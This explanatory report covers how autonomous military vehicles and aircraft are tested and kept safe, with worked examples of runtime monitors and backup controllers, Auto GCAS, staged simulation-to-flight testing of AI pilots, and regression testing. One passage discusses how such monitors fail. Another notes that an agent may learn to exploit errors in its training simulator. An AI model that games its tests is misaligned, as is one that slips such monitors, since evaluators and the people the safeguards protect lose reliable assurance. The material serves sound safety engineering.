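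When the machine hands over control, the person needs time to notice the alert, understand the scene and choose a command. Suppose these steps take 3, 10 and 3 seconds, and the radio link adds another second. A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h covers about 140 metres in those 17 seconds. If its sensors can recognise roadworks from only 60 metres away, it can give about 7 seconds' warning. A better display will not make up the difference, so the vehicle has to stop before it requests help.

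Those times are invented; real ones should come from trials with operators who are busy with other work. The design has to allow for slow responses as well as typical ones. Lyons and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which human performance after a failure fell most when the automation had been carrying out the actions itself. Operators of such systems get the least practice, so they may need more warning than others.

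Stopping first also helps when no operator answers. The vehicle can alert a second operator after 30 seconds and stay still until someone takes control. But it might be blocking an ambulance route, so pulling into a lay-by is better if it can reach one safely. An aircraft cannot stop, so its designers have to choose between circling, returning to base and landing.

Lyons and colleagues suggest that designers should be able to trace each transfer of control between the system and its user to the sensor readings that triggered it. They also suggest testing in varied scenarios to confirm that transfers happen at sensible moments, and having the system tell users when it is safe to take over.

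### Recording decisions for testers

An operator needs a short message, but a tester investigating a failure needs a full record. The Department of Defense uses the term "cognitive instrumentation" for tools built into an autonomous system that record its sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and how it reached each decision.

Suppose the supply vehicle drives on while someone is behind the lorry. The record might show that the camera picked up the person at 31 metres, that the tracking software deleted them when they went out of sight, and that the planner found a clear path. The camera and the planner worked correctly, so engineers need to repair the tracker. Without the record, they might spend months improving the camera. The department's guidebook claims that such data can distinguish between coding errors, poor algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors,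 which is the kind of diagnosis Sparrow and colleagues wanted.

The guidebook pairs these recordings with an interface that lets testers alter sensor readings, inject software faults and take manual control. They could replay the scene with the lorry, make the tracker keep the person in memory for longer, and see whether the vehicle brakes.

Instrumentation makes a system more complex and expensive, and it can produce more data than a team can analyse. It is also less useful for neural networks, because a record of millions of internal values shows what the network computed but not what the values mean. The guidebook acknowledges that some AI components will need other methods of explanation, and that few resources for cognitive instrumentation exist so far.

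Testers can also use the recordings to check the explanations on the operator's display. If the display shows a hidden pedestrian as the reason for a stop that a low-battery rule triggered, the explanation is false, even if it sounds plausible.

### Certifying transparency

Lyons and colleagues would make this kind of understanding part of certification. A 2010 US Air Force study called "certifiable trust in autonomous systems" the greatest technological barrier to using them more widely. Certifiers traditionally test safety-critical software one component at a time and expect the same input to always produce the same output. Software that adapts in use does not fit that approach, and nobody can test every combination of failures.

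The proposal keeps the existing checks and adds two more. The first verifies trustworthiness through transparency. Designers, testers and users each examine what they can learn about the system's intentions, view of the environment, task, analysis and role in the team. For the analysis, designers should be able to trace the logic to the code, testers should find that behaviour follows the programmed principles in varied situations, and users should be able to see why errors happen.

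The second is to validate trustworthiness through training scenarios that become harder as operators improve. The scenarios include poor communications, conflicting goals and incomplete sensor data. Instructors can slow the action down or ask operators to explain what the machine is doing. By the end, an operator should be able to tell under which conditions the machine is trustworthy.

This fits well with Tate's view that trustworthiness includes correct use by people. However, Lyons and colleagues do not report a trial of the whole method, and some of their criteria are vague. For example, they want an "intuitive" interface but set no pass mark. A testable version might require that, after looking at the display for five seconds, 95% of trained operators correctly state what the vehicle will do next.

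An interface can also raise trust without improving anything else. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner in which a robot guided people to a meeting room in a virtual world and then offered to lead them out in an emergency. People who had seen it lose its way tended not to follow. An apology or explanation straight after the mistake made no difference, but the same words just before the decision to evacuate restored trust completely, even though the robot was no better at finding the exit. Devitt similarly notes that ELIZA, an early conversation program, used simple grammatical tricks to win people's trust.

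Some proposed criteria would reward a charming but misleading interface. For example, such an interface could meet the criterion that the style of interaction should give users a sense of psychological safety and competence. Even accurate displays influence people through their wording. A 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure are the same forecast, but people tend to take more risks when they are thinking about losses. Chen and colleagues advise designers of military displays to present the chance of success.

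*Serious Gaming for Building a Basis of Certification via Trust and Trustworthiness*, a NASA paper, distinguishes the proven capability that certification requires from perceived capability. Certifiers can apply that distinction to displays by testing different interfaces on the same machine and including cases in which the machine is wrong, as Mercado's experiment did. A new display deserves credit for improving how people use the system if it leads them to accept more of the good advice and less of the bad, but not if they simply accept more of both.

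## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

Even with a good display, an operator may not have time to correct a machine's mistake. The supply vehicle's operator might need 17 seconds to take control, but a vehicle that is about to hit someone has only one or two. *Runtime assurance* puts a faster safeguard inside the machine. A monitor checks the autonomy while it runs, and a backup controller takes over when the system nears a limit.

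### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* is a common design. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its parts, and the table applies them to the supply vehicle.

| Part | Supply vehicle | What engineers must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | The driving software, including any neural networks | No proof of safety needed |
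| Monitor | Compares the distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance needed to stop | It detects every approach to the limit in time |
| Decision logic | Passes on the driving software's command or replaces it with the backup's | It always chooses the backup when the monitor signals danger |
| Backup controller | Brakes hard in a straight line | It stops the vehicle within the distance the monitor assumes |

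A command from the driving software takes effect only if the backup controller could still stop the vehicle safely afterwards. Engineers can therefore analyse speeds, distances and brakes to prove that the vehicle will not hit an obstacle it has detected. They don't have to prove anything about the neural network, and such networks are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

The proof doesn't get harder as the driving software grows, and engineers don't need to repeat it after each update. This avoids a lot of work when the software changes every few weeks, but only if the safeguard itself stays the same. Nielsen warns that changing, adding or removing an "enforcer" (a monitor that corrects the system) means verifying the whole system again, and that many enforcers are unverified.

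Engineers disagree about how much to verify the backup. Some want a simple backup that they can check thoroughly in advance. Others allow a complex one, even a neural network, because the monitor can test each escape route it proposes. If the backup fails to find a new safe route, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. This works only if the monitor's predictions are accurate, so much of the verification work shifts from the backup to the monitor.

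Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller. If the driving software steered towards a pedestrian every minute, the backup might prevent every collision, but the vehicle would rarely reach the depot.

A person can also act as the monitor. Under the US Air Force's VENOM programme, six modified F-16 fighters fly with autonomy software on top of their unchanged core avionics, according to Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026). A pilot commands the take-off and can override the software. This arrangement makes certification quicker but relies on the pilot noticing a problem in time.

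### When the monitor must switch

A state can be unsafe even if it breaks no rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't crashed yet, but no brake can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the vehicle within a *safe set*, the states from which the backup controller can still prevent a violation.

Engineers often describe the set of safe states with a function *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the system, such as its position and speed. A state is safe when *h*(*x*) is at least zero.

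Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h, slightly faster than the supply vehicle), brakes at 4 m/s² and takes 0.3 seconds to start braking. It covers 10 × 0.3 = 3 metres during the delay and 10² ÷ (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres while braking, which makes 15.5 metres in total. For an obstacle at distance *d* and a speed *v*, the function is:

*h* = *d* − 0.3*v* − *v*²/8

With an obstacle 20 metres ahead, *h* is 4.5 metres. At a steady 10 m/s, the vehicle uses up that margin in 0.45 seconds. If the backup starts when the obstacle is 15 metres away, *h* is −0.5 metres and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 2 m/s.

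The monitor has to check both the vehicle's current state and the state it would be in at the next check, because the vehicle moves between checks. Suppose the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the obstacle is 17 metres away, and the driving software commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². The vehicle is safe now, but by the next check it would be travelling at 10.2 m/s and would need 16.07 metres to stop, with only 15.99 metres left. The monitor therefore has to reject the command and brake immediately.

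Few systems have such a simple formula. For an aircraft, the monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the next state. It checks that the whole path is safe and ends where the aircraft can stay safe, such as in a circle clear of mountains. Longer simulations cover more situations but are more sensitive to errors.

A switch to full braking can be rough on passengers and machinery. Some filters adjust the command gradually instead, using a *barrier condition* on the rate at which *h* changes:

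d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here α is a function that increases with *h* and equals zero when *h* is zero. The margin is allowed to shrink quickly when the system is far from the limit, but not at all when it is at the limit, so the system cannot cross into the unsafe region.

For a simple example, ignore the 0.3-second delay, so that *h* = *d* − *v*²/8, and set α(*h*) equal to *h* per second. If *u* is the vehicle's acceleration, the margin changes at a rate of −*v* − *vu*/4. At 10 m/s the condition then requires *u* to be no more than (*h* − 10)/2.5:

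| Distance to obstacle | Margin *h* | What the filter allows at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 m | 10 m | Steady speed or braking |
| 17.5 m | 5 m | Braking at 2 m/s² or harder |
| 12.5 m | 0 m | Braking at the full 4 m/s² |

At each moment, the filter chooses the permitted command closest to the primary controller's command. The Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders can run their own code on a group of small robots over the internet, uses this method to prevent collisions. Its operators could not realistically check every user's program beforehand.

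Designers must also decide when the backup gives control back. An *unlatched* system returns it as soon as the danger signal stops, which can make control switch back and forth near the limit. A *latched* system waits for a separate condition, such as a set time or a person's approval.

### How Auto GCAS recovers an F-16

The US Air Force has used this approach in fighters since 2014, with a human pilot as the primary controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, distracted, or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of the service's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force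 and NASA.

The system works in five steps:

1. It takes the aircraft's position and motion from the navigation system.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain, adding a safety buffer.
4. If the path meets the buffered terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.
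5. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

The F-16 version always uses the same manoeuvre. Engineers can verify one manoeuvre in advance, older computers can predict it quickly, and pilots already know it from their training, though a system with more choices might find a better escape.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned him of his altitude and then told him to pull up, and his instructor radioed three times for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin says the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder himself. He could not respond to warnings while he was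 unconscious, which is the main argument for a system that acts without the pilot.

### The rule against nuisance interventions

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their aims in order as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order makes sense even for a collision-avoidance system, because a needless 5g pull-up could ruin an attack or injure someone, and pilots can switch the system off.

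"Do no harm" led to a list of situations in which the system must not act, including aerial refuelling, flying too slowly, and the failure of a subsystem it depends on. "Do not interfere" rules out activation during landing. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or choose a mode for low flying, which has smaller buffers and gives them less protection.

In 1995, researchers studied when an intervention counts as interference by having pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles. Each pilot started a recovery when they felt they had to, then rated its timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured *time available*, which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. They concluded that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available.

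At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds. The system's allowances for errors in navigation, terrain data and aircraft performance all have to fit within that time. If they don't, engineers must improve the data or accept either more nuisance recoveries or less protection.

The acceptable balance depends on the task. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because a false alarm causes only a short delay.

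### Its record of saves

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, which appears to be the latest official count. Lockheed Martin reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, but its page dates from about 2019 or 2020, so the current total may be higher. By then, more than 600 F-16s had the system. The Air Force began fielding it on the F-35 in 2019 and still maintains it on F-16s, as Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows.

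These counts are good evidence that the system saves lives, especially when the pilot was unconscious. They are less useful for estimating how often it works, because neither includes the crashes it failed to prevent or the recoveries it made needlessly. A conscious pilot might also have pulled up without help in some cases.

The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths, but that figure is a design goal, not a measured success rate. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of historical accidents (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). Even 12 successes in 12 independent emergencies would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate was above about 78%.

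The financial argument also rests on a forecast. Air Combat Command reports that Mapes, whose research helped persuade the Air Force to install the system, expected each dollar spent to save $65 worth of aircraft.

### Pilots' trust in Auto GCAS

The system "met fierce resistance" from pilots at first, despite its potential to save lives, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from an Australian air-safety society. The slides say that it had been in development since at least 1983, and attribute the trust it later gained to pilot interviews and surveys, visibility, transparent design and repeated redesign.

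Lyons and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots completed an online survey and then gave interviews of 20 to 60 minutes, which the researchers searched for common themes. Four influences on trust stood out:

- **Few false alarms.** This mattered most. Once the pilots' worries about interference had eased, they became much more accepting of the system.
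- **Reliable performance.** The pilots had seen the system work in tests.
- **A familiar manoeuvre.** It recovered the aircraft much as they would have done themselves.
- **Advance notice.** Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as the aircraft approaches a possible crash, so pilots can tell when a recovery is about to start.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot in the research on Auto GCAS warned that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. That would be disuse of the kind Parasuraman and Riley described, and it would leave pilots with no protection.

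The arrows might also encourage misuse. Lyons and colleagues point out that a pilot could use them to fly closer to the ground, or take more risks in combat believing that Auto GCAS will always intervene. Auto GCAS is designed for pilots who fly as they did before they had it. Lyons and colleagues did not measure whether such misuse occurred.

Fifteen test pilots can identify reasons for trust, but not how common those reasons are among other pilots. They had also seen far more of the system than most pilots. One of the researchers, Mark Skoog, had co-written a paper on the system's design and flight tests, so the team was not entirely independent of the programme.

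Later research studied pilots in ordinary service. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) began interviewing F-16 pilots over a longer period. Another 142 operational pilots answered an online survey, and their trust depended on features of the system, what they had learned about it, and the situation. Only about 12% of them had experienced an activation, so the rest had to base their trust on training, the system's reputation and an understanding of how it works.

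### Where monitors and backups fail

A monitor that receives bad data can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. If an F-16's navigation system wrongly reported which way was up, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To guard against this, engineers design the system to check for missing signals and impossible values, and to block the automatic recovery when it finds a fault. The pilot then has no automatic protection until the fault clears.

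Sensor errors are harder to catch when the readings are plausible. If a sensor puts an obstacle at 20 metres when it is at 15, the monitor in the earlier example calculates a margin of 4.5 metres, although the vehicle can no longer stop in time. A second sensor of a different type would help the monitor catch such errors. If the monitor instead shared the driving software's camera, both would miss any pedestrian the camera failed to detect.

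The assumptions about the vehicle can be wrong too. If a wet road halves the braking to 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 28 metres to stop instead of 15.5. Engineers could require 28 metres in all weather, but the vehicle would then stop unnecessarily for obstacles on dry roads. On a busy base it might hardly move, and its operators would be tempted to disable the monitor.

Some hazards have no boundary that engineers can write down. The Department of Defense lists defining safety limits and checking them in real time among the main difficulties of the method. It is easy to calculate whether a vehicle is keeping 15.5 metres from obstacles, but not whether it is getting in the way of an emergency. A vehicle could satisfy every collision rule and still block the ambulance route.

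*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies a similar gap in existing driving monitors, which check for collisions and whether the vehicle stays on the road. A command that passes these checks may still make the mission impossible. The proposed framework also checks whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. It would catch a detour that leaves too little budget to finish, but someone must first specify all the checkpoints and restrictions.

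Monitors can also conflict. An aircraft flying low may need to climb to avoid the ground and descend to avoid another aircraft. Engineers can build one system to search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but this is expensive and slow to develop. Separate monitors are easier to verify and replace, but the system then needs a way to choose between them. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. An aircraft using it might avoid a hillside by flying into prohibited airspace, which is acceptable in some missions but disastrous in others.

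Finally, the backup controller needs a safe state it can reach. An uncrewed aircraft with a failing engine over a city may not have one. The monitor can then only choose the least harmful outcome, which requires a judgement about harm that a stopping-distance formula doesn't include.

Runtime assurance also adds cost, computation, parts that can fail and ways for an attacker to get in. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it when a simple controller would do the job or when engineers can test the primary controller exhaustively.

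### Monitoring learned components

Neural networks most clearly need monitors, since engineers often cannot verify them in any other way. A monitor can be useful while the network is still learning. In *reinforcement learning*, software tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Designers can penalize dangerous actions, but this doesn't guarantee that the software will avoid them. A *shield* is a runtime monitor that blocks or replaces dangerous actions during training. Researchers have not settled how best to include one. For example, if the shield corrects every mistake and the software receives no penalty, the software may never learn to avoid those mistakes itself.

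The same monitors can protect a test vehicle during trials of unproven software, and records of their interventions can later support or weaken the case for using the software.

The guarantee is much weaker when a neural network supplies the monitor's information. The stopping-distance proof assumes that the vehicle has the obstacle's correct position. If a learned detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor can classify a path through that person as safe. Engineers can add a simpler sensor, such as radar, that measures the distance to any solid object without recognising it. This can prevent many collisions, but the sensor can't recognise a traffic officer's signal to stop.

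The Department of Defense describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy, one that always gives the same response to the same input. Its guidebook also suggests that monitors might use machine learning to detect unusual behaviour. A learned detector could catch problems that engineers had not anticipated, but they would have to verify it too, and they added the monitor because they could not verify a learned system. It is safer to let the detector request a switch to the backup controller and let only a simple, verified monitor force one.

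## Testing in stages from simulation to live operation

A runtime monitor can keep the supply vehicle from hitting an obstacle that its sensors have detected, but engineers still have to test whether the vehicle notices pedestrians, chooses sensible routes and calls the operator at the right moment, because the monitor can't ensure any of these. The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the autonomy when a validated monitor is on board, because the tests then only have to show that the risks stay within agreed limits.

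The department estimates that weather, terrain, traffic, threats and teammates can combine in billions or trillions of ways. Twelve factors with ten settings each make a trillion combinations. Only simulation can cover anything close to that number, and it is fast because it leaves out detail. Field exercises leave out much less, but a team can afford only a few. The department's guidebook therefore recommends combining many cheap, approximate tests with a few expensive, accurate ones.

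### What each stage can show

| Stage | What goes in | Evidence it produces | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | The mission and a simple model of the planned autonomy | Whether such a system would help, and which decisions it must get right | Whether anyone can build it |
| Faster-than-real-time simulation | The autonomy software and a simplified world | Performance in up to trillions of scenarios, and where it starts to fail | Effects that the model leaves out |
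| Tests on the target processor | The software on the computer it will use in service, fed by a real-time simulation | Whether it makes decisions in time | Whether real sensor data would look like the simulated data |
| Formal analysis | A mathematical model of the design and a property to check | A proof that the model always has the property, or a counterexample | Whether the model matches the real machine |
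| Operator-in-the-loop simulation | The same processor, connected to operators' controls | How people use the system, and whether their confidence in it is justified | How they would act in real danger |
| Live, virtual and constructive tests | The real machine with simulated threats or traffic | How it handles scenes too dangerous or costly to stage | Whether its sensors would detect the real thing |
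| Closed-range tests | The real machine and real objects, in conditions the testers choose | Accurate results for those conditions | What happens in situations nobody planned |
| Operational tests | The system, its users and other forces in a realistic exercise | Whether it helps them carry out the mission | Rare failures and the full range of enemy tactics |

Teams adapt this list to the system and widen the scope of their tests as they go. For the supply vehicle, they might begin with the camera and the software that detects people, then test everything that builds the vehicle's picture of its surroundings, then the whole vehicle, and finally several vehicles together.

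Tests on the target processor can expose delays that do not appear in a simulation on a faster computer. The supply vehicle's requirement allowed half a second for processing. Suppose its own computer needs 0.9 seconds when 30 people are in view. At 30 km/h, the vehicle travels more than 3 metres in the extra 0.4 seconds, which uses up nearly half of the safety margin in the 20-metre detection distance.

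Formal analysis can check every state that a model of the system can reach. Engineers might model the rules for passing control between remote operators, then use a program called a model checker to check whether two operators can ever steer at once. The program might find a sequence that testers might never think to try, in which the first operator's radio link drops, a second operator takes over, and the link then returns with the first operator still able to steer. The same method can't prove that the camera recognises people, because nobody can define mathematically what a person looks like.

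In live, virtual and constructive testing, *live* means real people using real equipment, *virtual* means real people operating simulated equipment, and *constructive* means both are simulated. The real supply vehicle could drive down an empty road while a soldier at a desk drives a simulated ambulance and a computer controls 50 simulated pedestrians. Nobody gets hurt if the vehicle fails to stop for a pedestrian. However, if the simulation sends the pedestrians' positions straight to the tracking software, the test does not exercise the camera. The department suggests starting with mostly constructive elements and adding live ones as the system matures.

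Operational tests add users who have their own work to do. Soldiers in an exercise may overload the vehicle, park across its route or send it out in a hurry, situations that scripted tests on a closed track tend to omit.

### Finding where performance breaks down

Engineers learn little from a test that the system is certain to pass or certain to fail. The guidebook recommends running large batches of tests that need few resources to find the conditions under which performance changes, then running the more accurate tests under those conditions. The illustrative example below applies this method to a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry.

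In simulation at 30 km/h, the vehicle stops in time if the person appears 20 metres ahead and hits them if they appear at 5 metres. A *boundary search* program concentrates its runs between those distances. It tries 12.5 metres, and the vehicle hits the person, so the boundary lies between 12.5 and 20 metres. The program halves the gap with each run and after five runs has narrowed the boundary to between 12.5 and 13 metres. Testing every half-metre would take about 30 runs. The method saves more runs when speed, light and walking direction vary too, and statistical tools then use the results of earlier runs to select each new one.

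The team next tests the vehicle on a track with dummies in its path at 12, 14 and 16 metres. According to the simulation, it should hit only the nearest dummy. On the track, it also hits the 14-metre dummy at about 2 m/s.

When accurate tests disagree with a large batch of simulations, the usual cause is a flaw in the model behind the batch. Here, recordings show that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage, while the simulated brakes worked instantly. The vehicle therefore needs about 14.5 metres to stop instead of 12.9. Engineers correct the model, check that it reproduces the track results, and run the whole batch again. The correction also lowers the speed limit near parked lorries, which was derived from the hazard analysis, from 22 km/h to about 20 so that the vehicle can still stop within 8 metres.

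Once the simulation results match the track results, the team adds components or harder conditions and repeats the cycle. A match in one set of conditions doesn't validate the simulator for others. For example, three good matches on a dry track don't show that it models ice correctly. Department policy requires officials to accredit each simulation for a specific intended use.

### Testing against an adversary

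An enemy can choose the conditions that make a system fail. *Adversarial testing* searches for those conditions, using software or a team of people who play the enemy, whereas a boundary search assumes that nobody is choosing conditions to defeat the system.

The guidebook describes a vehicle whose vision software has learned to stop for a certain shade of red, whatever the shape of the object. In ordinary tests the vehicle would appear to recognise stop signs. An adversarial search could gradually change the sign's shape, size and lettering, and record when the vehicle stops for something that is no longer a sign. Human testers could then hang red cloth beside the road to see whether it stops a whole convoy.

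Random tests might take a very long time to include red cloth in the right place. Even so, an adversarial test covers only the attacks that its designers or search software can produce, and a real enemy may think of something else. When a test finds a weakness, engineers have to repair the underlying cause, because a vehicle that learns only to ignore red cloth may still stop for a red jacket.

### The X-62A test aircraft

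The US Air Force has tested AI pilots in similar stages on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. The aircraft is a *surrogate*, a well-understood stand-in on which engineers can try autonomy software before installing it in the aircraft that will use it. The guidebook suggests testing first with simulated physics, then on small uncrewed aircraft, then on the X-62A, and finally on the operational aircraft.

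The earliest agents fought only in simulation. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which teams entered software for close-range, one-on-one air combat. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), the agency's Air Combat Evolution programme started with dogfights because human pilots also have to master them before attempting more complicated missions. One agent beat a human pilot in all five of their simulated matches, but The Washington Times (2024) reported that it had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. The agent was scored on winning, but in live flight it would also have to keep people safe.

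The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights in December 2022. Their opponents were simulated, so a collision was impossible. In September 2023 the aircraft faced a real F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first such encounter in the air.

The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to offensive ones before letting the two aircraft fly nose to nose. The deputy commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. A pilot on board could hardly have corrected a mistake in that time, so the testers needed the evidence from the easier manoeuvres first.

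The flights are evidence that AI can fly safely close to another aircraft, but they don't show how well it fights, because neither DARPA nor the laboratory said who won.

Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The team progressed quickly, going from installing the first live AI agents to the first dogfight in less than a year. But the 21 flights tested different versions of the software, so a good early result was only indirect evidence about the version that flew at the end.

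In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft criticised the X-62A tests for leaving out real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air combat. The paper also warned that the teams had worked with a fixed task and a fixed set of inputs and actions, which could become a greater handicap as missions grew more varied.

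### Have Remy and domain randomisation

The Have Remy project investigated how well an agent's training in simulation would carry over to a real aircraft. It relied on *domain randomisation*, in which engineers randomly vary the simulated world and machine, for example by changing the wind, adding noise to a sensor or making the controls sluggish. An agent that has practised with controls 10% faster and 10% slower than expected should cope if the real ones are 5% slower, but may not if they are 20% slower. Someone who knows the aircraft therefore has to choose the ranges.

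Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin spent 2025 training agents to evade missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes training that took hours and included billions of simulated missions. Participants told Aerospace America that the company built dozens of agents and tried them in simplified, randomised scenarios. The best moved to more accurate simulations. The Aviationist (2026) reported that these included a high-fidelity F-16 simulator, where students could watch the manoeuvres before flying them.

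At least five agents reached the last phase, which consisted of about six live flights in the autumn. A crew of two took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The agent then tried to dodge a simulated missile. The crew took back control when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit by it or exceeded a safety limit.

Most of the manoeuvres looked familiar to the pilots, but in one, an agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, which left the crew floating out of their seats. A simulated turn puts no force on anyone's body, so this kind of problem is easy to underrate before a live flight. The same manoeuvre might be acceptable in an aircraft with nobody inside.

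A Lockheed Martin executive told reporters, including one from Defense One (2026), that the aircraft had responded in a way that would keep the pilot alive. The participants agreed on a narrower claim, that the agents' skills had transferred from simulation to flight. The flights were meant to test that transfer, and in some scenarios escape was impossible. The result is encouraging, but the participants were judging their own project on a handful of flights, and they gave no evasion rates.

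Later tests addressed part of the 2025 criticism. In April 2026 an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). A related experiment used another developer's agent to test updated constraints meant to keep autonomous software within limits set by the operator. The intercepts showed that the aircraft can operate on data from one live sensor, but an enemy who jams that sensor would be a much harder test than a friendly jet. Agents that do well on the X-62A will also need testing in whatever uncrewed combat aircraft they eventually fly.

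### How the sequence can fail

A simulator can mislead testers even when its average results are right. Suppose the simulated supply vehicle and the real one both stop in 14.5 metres on average. If the simulated distances vary by only 10 centimetres and the real ones by 2 metres, the simulation will miss many collisions. The Department of Defense advises testers to compare the spread of the results as well as the average.

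Testing an agent in the simulator that trained it is also risky, since the agent may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. A second simulator from a different source makes this easier to detect. The department recommends government-owned simulators, partly to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's aims. It also warns that developers may withhold the software or interface details that testers need to build an accurate simulation.

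Other failures appear only when engineers put working parts together. Suppose two supply vehicles meet at a narrow gap, and each follows a rule to let oncoming traffic through. Each vehicle would pass every test on its own, but together they might wait until an operator intervenes. A rule that the vehicle on the left goes first won't help if each vehicle is on the other's left.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires developers of autonomous weapons to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. Even integration testing may miss such behaviour if it covers only a few combinations, so the department wants teams to examine interactions at several levels. Safeguards can also cause problems when they interact with people. A hazard analysis of the neural-network aircraft that Bowers and Thomas studied suggested that the manoeuvre for returning control safely to a human might itself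 be unsafe.

Cost and deadlines give managers a reason to skip stages. The live tests are the obvious ones to cut, because they are slow and expensive and the simulation may already show good results. In the example of the dummies, skipping the live tests would have left the brake error undiscovered. Skipping the simulation is no better, because the team would then have to find basic faults with a real vehicle.

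The guidebook concedes that its process may look cumbersome, but argues that early tests save money by removing the need for many full-system tests later. This is plausible for a complicated system but harder to justify for a simple one. The guidebook also counts delay as a risk, because troops may have to wait for equipment they need. The X-62A programme shows that a team can move quickly without going straight to the most dangerous test, but it had a dedicated aircraft, a crew who could take over and opponents who were helping with the test, which many programmes lack.

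A better way to save time is to field the system for fewer tasks. The army could start using the supply vehicle on one quiet route while testers test it on busier ones. This is a limited form of the task-based certification that some programmes use.

### Regression testing after a change

After a software change, engineers do *regression testing*: they rerun earlier tests to check that the system can still do what it could before. Teams usually automate these tests, and they add a new one whenever they discover a failure. For example, if the supply vehicle loses track of someone behind a lorry, every later version should have to pass a test that recreates that scene.

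The tests should include bad inputs as well as normal driving. Engineers can cut the radio link, fill the computer's memory or send the software nonsense data (fuzz testing), and check that the vehicle still stops safely. They can run most of these tests in simulation overnight, then repeat the most important cases on the track.

Rerunning every test after every software change would take too long. *Code isolation* reduces the work by separating safety-critical software, such as brake control, from the rest. Engineers still rerun every test after a change to brake control, but a short test is enough for an update that only changes the arrival-time display, if they have shown that the display can't affect the brakes.

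Isolation helps less when the change is inside a neural network. Suppose engineers retrain the person detector because it misses people who are crouching. The new version detects more of them, but it misses 2% of people carrying boxes, whom the old version almost always detected. Engineers therefore have to repeat the tests for every important group, including those the update was not supposed to affect.

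Results can also vary by chance. If a version that detects 99% of people misses someone during a rerun, the update may not have caused the miss. Testers need enough runs to compare the failure rates of the old and new versions, and they should set the acceptable difference before they see the results.

### Testing after acceptance

Many dangerous failures are so rare that testers are unlikely to see them before a system enters service. The Department of Defense therefore expects future autonomous systems to need testing after acceptance, including monitoring them in use, running regular trials in realistic conditions and having a team try to make them fail.

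The supply vehicle could record every hard stop, monitor intervention and request for help. Suppose the engineers assumed in simulation that a parked lorry hides a pedestrian on one trip in 1,000, but find from the records that it happens on one in 50. Even if the earlier tests were accurate, the estimate of risk was far too low, because the situation is 20 times as common as the engineers thought. They can use the service records to correct the simulation, as they used results from the track, and run the batch again.

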